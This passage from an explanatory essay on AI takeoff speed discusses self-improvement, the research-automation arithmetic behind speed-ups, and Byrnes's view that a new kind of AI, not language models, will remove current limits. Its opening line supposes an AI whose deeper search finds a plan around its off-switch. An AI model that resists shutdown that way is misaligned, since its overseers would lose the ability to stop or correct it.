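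But searching three more moves ahead is enough to find the off-switch plan. Similarly, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios for language models highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change the models' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

The pace also depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI took over a quarter of a company's research and did it instantly, the other three-quarters would still limit the speed-up to about 1.33 times. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half the work, or to speed up the parts that people still do.

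Byrnes expects the limits to disappear when somebody invents a different kind of AI from today's language models. He thinks language models will help that person but won't make the discovery themselves. Language models could also help with safety research, but he guesses that people already put perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort into making reinforcement-learning agents more powerful as into making them safe. He sees no reason for that to change if language models did the research.
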